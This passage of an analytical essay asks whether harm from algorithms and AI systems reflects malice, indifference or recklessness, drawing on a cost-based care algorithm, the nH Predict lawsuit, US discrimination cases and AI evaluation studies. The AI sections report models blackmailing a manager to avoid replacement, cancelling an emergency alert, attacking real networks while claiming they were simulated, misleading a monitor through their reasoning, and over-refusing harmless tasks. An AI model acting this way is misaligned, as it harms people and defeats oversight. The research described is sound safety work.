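This doesn't show why anyone chose cost as the label. A designer who knew about the gap in spending and wanted to exclude Black patients could have made the same choice. But cost was a very common choice. The Society of Actuaries had judged the ten most widely used programs by how well they predicted cost, and non-profit hospitals, universities and government agencies had built similar ones. Cost was also easy to measure, and one aim of the extra care was to reduce it.

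Using cost to measure need can be careless even if it is common practice. Researchers had known for at least two decades that the United States spends less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests that data scientists may not have realised how much unequal access to care would affect a proxy based on cost. Compliance staff may not have known how to audit for it, and doctors may not have known that a low score could result from years of too little treatment. If so, people overlooked a risk they could have discovered, which is careless but not reckless. An executive who suspected the problem and decided not to check would have been reckless.

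Obermeyer and colleagues reported their analysis to the manufacturer, which repeated it on 3,695,943 patients across the country. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. When the study appeared, the new label was still experimental, and they hoped to build it into a later version of the product.

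The program was the same after the manufacturer heard the news, and the harm was still unrepresented in it. But the manufacturer is also an optimising system, and it could now foresee the harm. If it had kept selling the old version without considering the patients, the harm would have become a disregarded side effect of its choices. The same is true of a hospital that read the study and kept using cost to measure need. A hospital that considered the patients but decided that the savings mattered more would have given them some weight, though perhaps far too little.

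The manufacturer's cooperation is weak evidence that it was not simply indifferent. The new label was easy to try because it needed no new data or training method, and the researchers were about to publish. A company that cared only about its reputation might have done the same. We would learn more if a company accepted a fix that lost it customers, or refused one that had no downside for it.

Hospitals and regulators have since paid more attention to such problems. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* includes a question about whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' needs or outcomes, which would have exposed the problem with the cost label. Other reforms deal with software that uses race explicitly. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* reports that a panel of the American Thoracic Society decided in 2023 that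 doctors should stop considering race when they interpret lung tests. In 2024 the US health department adopted a rule that requires hospitals and insurers to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools with inputs that measure race, sex, age or certain other characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. A hospital that checked only whether race was an input would still have missed the problem with the cost program.

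### The lawsuit over nH Predict

The manufacturer of the cost program learned about the harm from outsiders. In a lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, patients and their families allege that the company knew its software was leading to wrongful denials and kept using it.

The software, nH Predict, comes from naviHealth, which a UnitedHealth subsidiary bought in 2020. It compares a patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient will need after leaving hospital. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, describes what happened to Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. Lokken's family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died. His estate is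 the lead plaintiff in the lawsuit against UnitedHealth, which began in November 2023. Humana, another insurer that used nH Predict, faces a similar lawsuit.

UnitedHealth Group describes the software differently in its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), as a tool that helps staff and patients plan future care. The company says its roughly 2,000 care coordinators (nurses, therapists and similar professionals) are allowed to approve coverage but not to deny it. If they can't tell whether a patient qualifies, one of about 122 doctors reviews the case individually and decides.

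The main claims have very different standing:

| Claim | Who makes it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors to deny coverage. | The plaintiffs | UnitedHealth denies it, and the court has not decided. |
| Patients who appealed won about 90% of the time, but only about 0.2% of patients appealed. | The plaintiffs | The court has made no finding on it. |
| In 2023 naviHealth told staff to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted number of days. | The news site STAT, from internal documents | It is a press report, not a court finding. |
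| UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after hospital more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. | Senate investigators, in a 2024 report | It is a congressional finding that the court has cited, but the court has not ruled on the cause. |

In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several of the claims because federal law overrides them. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the plaintiffs may still argue that UnitedHealth broke its contracts and its duty of good faith, because its insurance documents said that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. One loss they claim, according to *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), is that members paid for a human review they did not get and would have paid less if they had known. A court could accept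 this claim without deciding whether anyone at UnitedHealth cared about the patients.

In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, UnitedHealth Group denies the central allegations and notes that the court has not certified the case as a class action. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) had given the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for certification and expected the case to be ready for trial in December 2027. The court changed at least one of the earlier deadlines in September, so these dates may also change.

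### What the evidence could show

The 90% figure is the share of appeals that patients won, though critics often quote it as the software's error rate. If the company issued 100,000 denials, and patients appealed 0.2% of them and won 90% of those appeals, there would be 200 appeals and 180 reversals. The other 99,800 denials might have been mostly wrong or mostly right. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true error rate may well be lower than 90%. A high reversal rate is also normal for private Medicare plans. Potter reports that they denied 3.2 million requests in 2023, that patients appealed about 12% of these denials, and that more than 80% of the appeals succeeded.

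The reversals are better evidence of what the company knew. After 180 out of 200 appeals had succeeded, managers would have had good reason to suspect that many other patients had wrongly lost care too. If they considered this but carried on without checking, they may have been reckless. If they counted on patients not appealing, the plan would have saved money partly because patients didn't appeal, and the harm would begin to look like a means to that saving. The reversal rate can't show that managers counted on this, but an email that forecast savings on the assumption that few people would appeal could.

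In March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve and whether they designed it to replace doctors' decisions. The order also covered projected savings, staff incentives, reviews by the company's AI board and records of government inquiries into its use of AI for these claims. The court did not require the source code, the data or the rules behind the tool, because it was not persuaded that they were relevant to the contract claims.

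We could learn little about UnitedHealth's attitude from the code alone. A program that predicts 19 days of care has the same code whether a nurse uses the number to plan a patient's return home or a manager uses it as a limit. We might learn more from the training data. If nH Predict was trained on how long earlier patients stayed, and insurers had cut some of those stays short, its predictions could repeat the cuts. Short stays would then look like low need, as low spending did in the program that Obermeyer and colleagues studied. Without the data and the label, the plaintiffs will find it hard to show whether this happened. Even if it did, it would be evidence of a harm that the software didn't represent, not of ill will.

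UnitedHealth argued that its normal efforts to maximise profit do not show bad faith, and it pointed out that Medicare expects private plans to limit unnecessary care. A document forecasting savings from shorter stays is consistent with an honest belief that many patients were staying too long. It would be more damaging if the company had estimated how many of the saved days patients needed, and had then counted the savings from those days like any others.

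Staff incentives can show how much patients' needs counted in practice, whatever the company's policies. For a predicted stay of 20 days, the reported 1% target allows a difference of less than five hours. If naviHealth applied it to each patient, staff could hardly have adjusted a stay to the patient's recovery without missing the target. If it applied the target to an average across many patients, staff could have extended some stays and shortened others. Potter writes that staff who missed the target risked discipline whatever the patient's own doctor said. Disciplinary records could show whether managers made exceptions for patients who were still ill, and whether they ever objected when a stay was too short.

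A doctor's signature on a denial doesn't show that the doctor decided independently of the prediction. The doctors in the earlier study could overrule the cost program but rarely changed the result much. A fair test would give reviewers the same cases with and without the predicted number of days. It would support UnitedHealth's account if the prediction made no difference to their decisions. If denials followed the prediction even when the medical notes supported continuing care, the signatures would be much weaker evidence of independent judgment. The agency that runs Medicare told insurers in February 2024 that a predicted length of stay cannot by itself justify ending this kind of care.

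Denials rose after 2019, perhaps because UnitedHealth began refusing care that patients needed, or perhaps because it stopped paying for care that they didn't. To tell which, investigators would need to know what happened to the patients, for example how many soon returned to hospital.

UnitedHealth's response to warnings may be the most useful evidence, because it shows what people did once they could no longer claim ignorance. When patients began winning their appeals, the company could have looked for similar cases among those who had not appealed. The records of its AI board and of government inquiries may show whether it did. Correcting only the 180 denials in the example above would fit a company that gave the patients no weight and responded only when forced to.

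None of this would show malice in the strict sense. An insurer that wanted patients to suffer would have a reason to interfere when they found care elsewhere. Lokken's family paid for his care themselves, and nothing in Potter's account suggests that UnitedHealth tried to stop them.

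## Language models that face a choice between a goal and human safety

Researchers can rerun a language model's decision with one detail changed, which nobody can do with an insurance company's decisions. Since 2025 they have put many models in charge of imaginary businesses, hospitals and computer systems to see what happens when a target conflicts with somebody's safety.

### ManagerBench

*ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 2,440 short management problems. Each states a goal, such as raising a farm's crop yield, and explains how the company will measure success. The model must choose between an option that meets the goal and one that falls short. In 1,428 of the problems, the option that meets the goal harms people, for example by causing minor injuries to the farm's workers.

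The problems make the harmful option tempting. They describe the harm as statistically small and hard to trace, mention that competitors already do the same, and put pressure on the model, for example with a warning that the company may shut it down if it misses the target. A panel of 25 people checked some of the problems. They generally agreed on which option was more harmful and rated the problems' realism 4 out of 5 on average.

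The other 1,012 problems are a control set, in which meeting the target damages only cheap, replaceable objects such as furniture. A model might avoid harming the farm workers because it gives weight to their welfare, or because it avoids any option that mentions damage. If it also misses its target to protect furniture, the second explanation may be the right one.

The combined score in the table is the harmonic mean of the first two columns. If a model spares people in H% of the first set and meets its target in P% of the control set, its score is 2HP/(H + P), which is low whenever either figure is low. The last column shows how often the models spared people when also told that they must achieve their goal and that nothing else matters.

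| Model | Spared people (%) | Met the target by damaging objects (%) | Combined score | Spared people when told nothing else matters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 7 | 98 | 13 | 1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21 | 97 | 34 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, limited thinking | 34 | 48 | 40 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 44 | 97 | 61 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56 | 85 | 67 | 1 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 87 | 44 | 59 | 76 |
| GPT-5, low effort | 89 | 42 | 57 | 79 |
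| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96 | 13 | 23 | 90 |

The combined score is a poor measure of concern for people. A program that chose by coin toss would score 50, more than double Claude Sonnet 4's score. The two separate columns are more informative. Claude Sonnet 4 almost never harmed anyone, but it also refused to damage objects in 87% of the control problems, so most of its good record could come from general caution. GPT-4o plainly distinguished people from objects, since it damaged objects nearly every time but harmed people in about 56% of cases.

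The larger gap between GPT-4o's two rates doesn't show that it cared more about people than Claude Sonnet 4 did. Claude Sonnet 4 damaged objects so rarely that its two rates could not differ by much, and it harmed people only about a third as often. The control set shows how much of a model's restraint could exist without any concern for people, but it can't show that the concern is missing.

The models recognised the harm. Simhi and colleagues asked them to rate which option was more harmful to humans, on a scale where 1 meant the option meeting the target was much more harmful and 4 was neutral. People's ratings averaged 2.1 for the problems with human victims, and the models' averages ranged from 1.1 to 3.0. Qwen3-8B rated the harm as most severe and chose the harmful option most often, while Claude Sonnet 4 rated it as least severe and chose that option least often. Simhi and colleagues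 conclude that the models perceive harm well enough but have the wrong priorities. The ratings came from a separate question, so a model might not have been considering the harm when it made its choice. However, some models acknowledged in their answers that the option they were choosing was harmful.

So the models did represent these harms. In the farm example, the injuries are a side effect because they don't help the crop, but the models didn't entirely disregard such effects. All of them became less willing to choose the harmful option when it affected 15% of people instead of 5%. As in Jaipersaud and Creager's experiment, this counts against indifference. Several, including GPT-4o and Gemini, were also more willing to cause harm when the benefit was 50% instead of 10%. Like the caring scheduler, the models seem to have given people some weight, but too little.

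The extra instruction complicates this. "Nothing else matters" is an order to give people zero weight, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which spared people in 56% of cases without it, obeyed almost completely. If one sentence can set how much weight a model gives to human welfare, that weight is at least partly the choice of whoever writes the instructions.

ManagerBench can't distinguish malice from indifference, because the harmful option always does more for the goal, so a malicious model and an indifferent one would both choose it every time. Some problems would need a harmful option that also failed to achieve the goal. The format also prevents models from suggesting a third option, as a real manager might. In a few answers, models mentioned that they might be in a test. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

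### Choosing who gets the kidney

ManagerBench sets people's safety against a company's target, whereas a rationing problem requires the model to choose between people. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) asked nine models which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. In one experiment, the patients differed in age, how much they drank and how many family members depended on them. Each model answered the same 14 questions 60 times, and the researchers compared the answers with those of people in an earlier study.

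The models mostly chose as the majority of people did, favouring younger patients and lighter drinkers. Their choices differed on dependents, and Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured patients with fewer of them. The models' choices were also much more uniform. They chose the less popular patient between 0.2% and 6% of the time, whereas people did so 17% of the time. In a hundred such cases, the less popular patients would get about 17 of the kidneys if a hundred doctors decided, but might get six or none if one of these models decided every case.

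In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) examined whether models hold patients responsible for their own illness. They compared two patients, A and B, of whom only B had damaged their health by drinking, smoking or taking drugs. They tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 19 configurations.

Models and people agreed about responsibility. On a scale from 1 to 5, people gave patient B an average of 4.42 for responsibility for the behaviour, and the models gave 4.43. But they did different things with that judgement:

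| Who decides | Gave the kidney to patient A |
|---|---|
| People | 67.6% |
| Models without extended reasoning | 24.7% |
| Models with extended reasoning | 9.4% |

Most configurations chose at random nearly every time. Exceptions included Llama 4 Scout, which almost always chose patient A, and GPT-5.4-mini, which chose patient B in about a fifth of its answers. What patient B knew or could have known about the risks affected the models much more than it affected people. Models without extended reasoning chose patient A 37% of the time when patient B knew about the risks, but only 13% when patient B had no way to find out.

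The earlier study had found that models rarely chose to toss a coin. Hosseini and colleagues repeated their own question with the words "flip a coin" and still got random allocation, so the wording doesn't explain the difference between the two studies' results. They attribute it to their scenario, in which the two patients differed in only one way and the models did not act on that difference.

A model that chooses at random may be giving both patients equal weight, or it may be giving neither any weight, since a system indifferent to both would also have no preference between them. The evidence favours equal weight. Models rated deciding on the basis of patient B's behaviour as more unfair than people did, averaging 5.6 out of 7 against 3.9. Hosseini and colleagues also read the reasoning that models wrote before answering. When a model held patient B highly responsible but still chose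 at random, it usually acknowledged the responsibility, then set it aside for the sake of fairness.

Hosseini and colleagues offered the models three choices (patient A, patient B or a random draw), all of which save someone. The test would be more convincing if the models could also leave the kidney unused. A model that gave both patients equal positive weight would never do this, while an indifferent one might do it to save a little paperwork. The researchers also told each model to answer as a participant in a study, so the models may have been imitating a fair-minded participant.

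### Recovering the weight from a model's choices

In emergency triage, a model that advises patients can send home somebody who needed emergency care, or it can send somebody to hospital unnecessarily and use up staff time that other patients need. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) describes a way to estimate how heavily a model weighs one error against the other. The researchers ask the model how likely it is that a patient needs emergency care, and separately ask what the patient should do. They then look for the ratio between the two weights that best explains its advice across many cases.

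Suppose a model recommends emergency care whenever it thinks the probability is above t. At that threshold the two expected costs must be equal:

t × cost of a missed emergency = (1 − t) × cost of an unnecessary visit.

If t is 10%, the model treats a missed emergency as nine times as bad as an unnecessary visit, and if t is 50%, it treats them as equally bad.

The method separates two failures that would look identical to a patient. A model might underestimate the risk, putting it at 2% when the true figure is 40%, and send the patient home. Or it might correctly put the risk at 40% but give it too little weight, sending the patient home because its threshold is 50%. An investigator can tell which happened without seeing inside the model, provided that the probability the model outputs when prompted is the one it acts on.

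### Blackmail as a means

In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), models harmed a person who was an obstacle to their goals. The study put 16 models from several companies in charge of email at a fictional firm and gave them an ordinary business goal. In the best-known scenario, the model learns that a manager is having an affair and that he intends to replace it with a system that has a different goal. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

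The blackmail is harm as a means, because the threat works only if the manager is afraid of it. The best evidence is that no model blackmailed anyone in a control condition where nobody planned to replace the model and its goal didn't conflict with the firm's. If the models had wanted to hurt the manager for its own sake, they could still have used the affair against him. The control had to remove both the planned replacement and the goal conflict, as in Aditya and Gerson's experiment, because either one alone was enough to lead some models to blackmail.

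The models' written reasoning supports the same conclusion. Several noted that blackmail was unethical and foresaw the harm, but chose it as their best chance of avoiding replacement.

In a more extreme scenario, the executive is trapped in a room and will die unless an automatic alert brings help, but the model can cancel the alert. Most of the models canceled it in at least some runs. In Quinn's terms this is elimination, because the model benefits only from the executive's absence.

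Sceptics object that the experiment's set-up suggested the outcome. The firm's emails contain very little besides the plan to replace the model and a secret the model could use to stop it, which is a familiar plot in thrillers. A language model learns by predicting text, so it may just be continuing the story. Anthropic accepted that the scenarios were contrived and left few alternatives to harm, and it knew of no such case in real use at the time.

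Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was probably in a test. We would expect the opposite if it had only been continuing an obviously fictional story. But the researchers didn't assign these beliefs at random. They sorted the runs afterwards by what the model had written, and whatever made it decide that a scenario was real may also have made blackmail more likely. Even if the model was only continuing a story, the behaviour would not be safe, because a real company's emails could contain the same plot.

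### Ignoring signs that the victims were real

In 2026 models broke into real computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. Anthropic assessed four such incidents in September. Each model had to find a hidden piece of data on a practice network. It was told it had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left it connected. The models attacked real companies or, in the case of Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that outside organisations installed.

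Claude Mythos 5 carried out these attacks deliberately but was reckless about whether they had real victims. Similarly, someone who shoots at what they think is a shop dummy, after ignoring several signs that it is a person, fires on purpose but is reckless about killing. The model kept writing that everything around it was simulated. In July, Anthropic largely accepted these statements and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It later withdrew that view and said it shouldn't have relied so heavily on the model's stated beliefs.

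One reason was an experiment in which Anthropic took the system outputs the model had seen during the incident and showed them one at a time to fresh copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs came from real systems, whereas the original model had clearly said so for about 1%. The model could recognise the evidence but interpreted it differently once it was committed to a plan.

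Publishing the package was reckless, rather than an honest mistake, only if the model was aware of the risk. Anthropic paused copies of the incident at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Around the time it committed to its plan, it said yes in up to 88% of its answers. That figure fell to about 15% over the next couple of hundred actions and was close to zero by the time it published the package. So the model seems to have been aware of the risk when it made the decision, and to have persuaded itself afterwards that the risk wasn't real.

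At one point the model put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was going ahead despite those odds, it called the figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1–2% or less. The decision seems to have shaped the estimate, so triage researchers who rely on stated probabilities would have trouble with a model like this.

Anthropic also replayed parts of the incidents with small changes:

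| Model | What Anthropic changed | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Added signs that the target was real | It said the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from 11%, but went ahead about as often as before. |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Added a line stating outright that the system was on the public internet | It never continued by the same route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated one. |
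| Claude Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the company had existed for years | It went on accessing the company's site in 67% of replays, compared with 69% before. |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Added a notice on the site that access was not permitted | It accessed the site in 23% of replays, mostly just to read pages. |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Added a message from the operator forbidding access | It stopped in every replay. |
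| An internal research model | Said that it could abandon a broken task without penalty | It gave up every time, within four turns of finding that its original target had gone. |

The last row is good evidence against malice, because the research model attacked strangers when it couldn't finish its task and stopped once it had an alternative. The second and fifth rows are also evidence against malice, since a model that wanted to hurt people would have had no reason to stop when it learned that they were real. These two rows are evidence against complete indifference as well, although a model might obey a clear prohibition without giving any weight to the people the prohibition protects.

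"Reckless" doesn't fit the four incidents equally well. Claude Opus 4.7 knew that it was attacking a real company, but assumed that the organisers of the exercise had arranged it. When Anthropic asked who had given permission, the model admitted every time that nobody had. In replays, it raised the question of permission unprompted only 1.5% of the time. That looks more like carelessness, since it hardly considered the risk. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its task impossible and tried to give up eight times, but a fault in the test stopped it.

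#### What the internal evidence adds

Reasoning traces can be misleading. An automated monitor that Anthropic ran over the Mythos 5 incident flagged about 1% of the actions. When the researchers removed the model's written reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. The model's repeated statements that nothing was real had misled the monitor as well.

The researchers therefore also examined the model's internal activity. One of their tools describes in words what the activity at a given point seems to represent. In its reasoning for 234 actions, Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, but for 44 of those actions the tool's description included the idea that the surroundings were real. This suggests some doubt that the model didn't express. However, the tool's descriptions can be false, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence. Some descriptions presented the model as "building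 a justification for continuing", but Anthropic points out that this may only summarise the text the model was writing at the time.

In 13% of its answers to the normal question, the model admitted that its actions might do real harm. This rose to 27% when the question came as a private note that the operators wouldn't read. The difference is another hint that the model didn't sincerely believe everything was simulated, since the audience should then have made no difference to its answers.

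#### Was it only a test?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in July 2026 after deliberately giving models internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 exceeded the limits of the exercise in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it tried to get harmful code into a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that nobody came to real harm.

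That incident combined two kinds of harm. The model deceived the maintainer as a means to its goal, because its plan needed the maintainer's consent. It was reckless only about whether the maintainer existed.

One objection is that hacking was to be expected, because testers told these models to behave like hackers and switched off the usual safeguards. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. When it recreated the situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about a third. But in every one of those runs the model correctly treated its surroundings, or the people in them, as fake. Harming an imaginary person isn't reckless if you have good grounds for thinking they are imaginary.

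In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran Mythos 5 in simulated copies of the AISI test and found that it often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies, and recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. This seems right for Mythos 5, since it also said it was in a simulation when it was on the real internet.

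The blackmail experiment and these incidents also show that a model may behave better or worse when it believes it is being tested. Claude Opus 4 behaved better when it wrote that it was in a test, perhaps because a test means somebody is watching. Mythos 5 treated the idea of a simulation as permission, because a simulation has no victims. We therefore can't infer from a model's statement that "this isn't real" whether it would be more or less dangerous outside the laboratory.

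The testers also took risks. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that the incidents of summer 2026 arose from different failures but shared a lack of monitoring. His explanation is compatible with Anthropic's, because a person who leaves a dangerous machine unattended can be careless even if the machine's behaviour is also at fault.

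### Training that makes a model sound malicious

The most malicious-looking behaviour came from a model trained to write insecure code. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues gave GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security flaws and doesn't tell the user. When they then asked it a selected set of open questions unrelated to programming, about 20% of its answers were hostile or harmful, such as saying that AI should enslave humans or giving dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

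In a control experiment, the researchers trained another copy on the same flawed code, but with requests in which the user asked for the flaws, for instance to teach a class about security. This copy hardly ever gave hostile answers, so the flawed code alone wasn't the cause. The first copy seems to have learned something from examples in which an assistant harms a person who trusts it.

*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect in models trained on bad medical advice, reckless financial advice or dangerous tips about extreme sports instead of code. These models gave hostile answers to up to 40% of the test questions, and even quite small models showed the effect.

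This hostility could be called malice because it served no evident purpose. Nobody had threatened to replace these models or given them a goal that people stood in the way of. Bad medical advice also hurts the person who asked for it without benefiting the model. But some hostile answers included a further reason for harming people, such as the model's own safety or power, which would make the harm a means to that end.

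Evidence from inside the models suggests instead that the harmful training led them to adopt a bad character. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) identifies patterns of internal activity that became stronger after this training. The most important, labelled a "toxic persona", was most active in ordinary text on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it in a normal model produced hostile answers, and suppressing it in a hostile model reduced them. Some of the models that reason in writing described themselves as playing a bad character. Training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour undid most of the damage.

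A sceptic can reasonably say that these models are playing villains. Training gave them many examples of an assistant that secretly harms people, and the easiest way to predict such an assistant is to imitate the kind of character who would do that. Role-playing would also explain why a model can call for human slavery in one answer and be perfectly helpful in the next four, since people who hate somebody are usually more consistent.

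Role-play is a weaker excuse for a model than for an actor. An actor who plays a poisoner doesn't poison anyone, but a patient who follows harmful advice from a model playing a doctor gets just as ill as if the model weren't playing a role. Still, if the model is playing a role, the malice may belong to a character it can take up and drop rather than to a lasting goal of the system.

Anthropic's September assessment describes a case in which narrow training changed a model's actions as well as its words. Anthropic had deliberately trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 to cheat on its tasks. In a simplified simulation of an attack on an outside company, this variant carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary models ever did. But the attack was the only way to complete the task, so the variant harmed the outside company as a means to that end.

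To find malice in the strict sense, researchers would have to offer a model trained in this way something it had learned to pursue, in exchange for not harming someone. An indifferent model would accept. A model that used harm as a means would also accept, provided the offer was worth more to it than what it could gain through the harm. A model that refused every offer, however large, would be harder to describe as anything but malicious, although a sceptic could still say that it was playing the role of a villain.

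## Tennessee's limit on hospital days: how the law treats harm without ill will

Courts have to infer a defendant's attitude from records and testimony about a decision, because they can't offer the defendant a series of bargains to find out what it wants. Legal rules settle beforehand how much that attitude matters. One of the leading American cases on those rules arose from a shortage of money.

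In 1980 Tennessee expected its Medicaid programme to exceed its $388 million budget by $42 million. Medicaid uses state and federal money to pay for the medical care of people with low incomes. As the U.S. Supreme Court explains in *Alexander v. Choate* (1985), the programme's directors decided to lower the limit on the hospital days it would pay for from 20 to 14 per patient each year.

Before the cut took effect, a group of patients sued under section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973, which forbids programmes that receive federal money to discriminate against disabled people. They offered evidence that disabled patients needed long stays far more often than other patients, but did not allege that Tennessee wanted to harm anyone.

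| Annual limit | Disabled hospital patients who would need more days | Other hospital patients who would need more days |
|---|---|---|
| 19 days | 16.9% | 4.2% |
| 14 days | 27.4% | 7.8% |

The 19-day figures roughly represent the old 20-day limit. Between 19 days and 14, the gap between the groups grows from 12.7 to 19.6 percentage points, but the ratio falls from about 4.0 to 3.5. An auditor would therefore conclude that the cut made the inequality worse if they compared the gaps, but that it reduced the inequality if they compared the ratios.

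The cut could save money only because some patients would otherwise have stayed for more than 14 days, so refusing to pay for those days was how Tennessee balanced its budget. The patients' disabilities played no part in this, because the state would have saved just as much on long stays by people who weren't disabled. If a charity had offered to pay for the extra days, Tennessee would have had no reason to object.

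### Why the Court upheld the limit

Tennessee argued that section 504 forbids only intentional discrimination. The Court doubted this, because Congress had seen discrimination against disabled people as mostly the result of "thoughtlessness and indifference". One of the law's central aims was to remove architectural barriers, such as steps in front of a building. A ban on intentional discrimination alone would not have covered these, because architects don't put steps there in order to keep wheelchair users out.

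The Court was equally reluctant to forbid every rule that burdens disabled people more than others, because officials would then have to study the effects of each proposal before adopting it. They might have to do so separately for each kind of disability, since a shorter limit would matter much less to blind people, who seldom need hospital stays. Other groups with similar legal protection could demand the same studies. The Court therefore assumed, without deciding, that section 504 covers some unintended effects, and asked whether it covered this one.

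The justices unanimously held that it did not. A programme must give disabled people meaningful access to the benefit it offers, which may require reasonable adjustments. But the benefit here was 14 days of hospital care, on the same terms for everyone, not "adequate health care". A lower court had also found that 14 days would fully serve 95% of the disabled people eligible for the programme. That figure includes eligible people who never went into hospital, whereas the 27.4% counts only those who did.

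Whether the limit treats disabled patients equally depends on how we describe the benefit. Everybody gets the same if the benefit is 14 days in hospital, but disabled patients are much more likely to go without if it is enough hospital care to recover. Counting days hides unequal needs, much as predicting cost did in the care algorithm. The federal government had warned the Court that laws against discrimination would mean nothing if officials could build every discriminatory policy into the definition of the benefit.

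The patients also proposed that Tennessee save money by replacing its annual limit, a kind only ten states had, with a set number of days for each illness, such as appendicitis. The state could choose the numbers to fit its budget. A committee of the state legislature had recommended a plan of this kind. The Court held that section 504 did not require it, even if it would have met the budget with less harm to disabled patients. An official who gives those patients no weight has no reason of their own to look for a less harmful plan at the same price, and under this ruling section 504 does not require them to look for one.

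### "Because of" and "in spite of"

Plaintiffs who claim a government violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection must prove a discriminatory purpose. The standard definition comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979). For most official jobs in its civil service, Massachusetts ranked every veteran who passed the exam above every other candidate, whatever their marks. More than 98% of the state's veterans were men.

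Helen Feeney, who was not a veteran, got the second-highest mark in a 1971 exam for a job with the Board of Dental Examiners. The preference for veterans put her sixth, behind five male veterans. Two years later she came third in another exam and was ranked behind 12 male veterans, 11 of whom had lower marks.

The legislators must have known that the preference would keep women out of many good jobs, and the Court called it disingenuous to say otherwise. But it held that a discriminatory purpose means choosing a policy at least partly "because of" its bad effects on a group, not merely "in spite of" them. The justices found no such purpose, by seven votes to two. The law had always covered women who had served, and it disadvantaged about 1.9 million men as well as nearly 3 million women.

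The phrase "because of" covers both malice and harm used as a means. Legislators who kept women out of good jobs to win men's votes would have had a discriminatory purpose even if they bore women no ill will. Indifference doesn't fit either "because of" or "in spite of" well. Acting in spite of a harm means counting it as a reason against acting, and an indifferent government gives the harm no weight. But the plaintiff has to prove "because of", so an indifferent government wins.

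Effects can still be evidence of purpose. The U.S. Supreme Court gave the example of *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886), in which San Francisco officials had refused laundry permits to about 200 Chinese applicants while granting nearly all the others. Nobody could offer an innocent explanation for that pattern. An effect as inevitable as the one on women in Massachusetts also supports a strong inference that somebody wanted it. But the Court called such an inference "a working tool, not a synonym for proof", and thought that the aim of helping veterans better explained the Massachusetts law.

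Justice Thurgood Marshall, who later wrote the opinion in *Choate*, dissented. He pointed out that legislators usually act for several reasons, so wanting to help veterans doesn't rule out wanting to confine women to traditional roles. When a foreseeable effect is so lopsided, he argued, the state should have to prove that sex played no part. Most other states gave veterans a few extra exam points instead. Until 1971, Massachusetts had exempted jobs for which an agency specifically requested women, which were mostly low-grade clerical and secretarial posts.

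The exemption is good evidence that the legislators knew what the preference did to women, but weaker evidence that they wanted that effect. We might learn more by asking whether they would have kept the preference if most veterans had been women and it had kept men out of good jobs. If they would have dropped it, we could infer that they gave women's careers less weight than men's. That would be a serious form of unequal treatment, but a plaintiff might still be unable to show that they chose the policy because it harmed women.

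### Deliberate indifference

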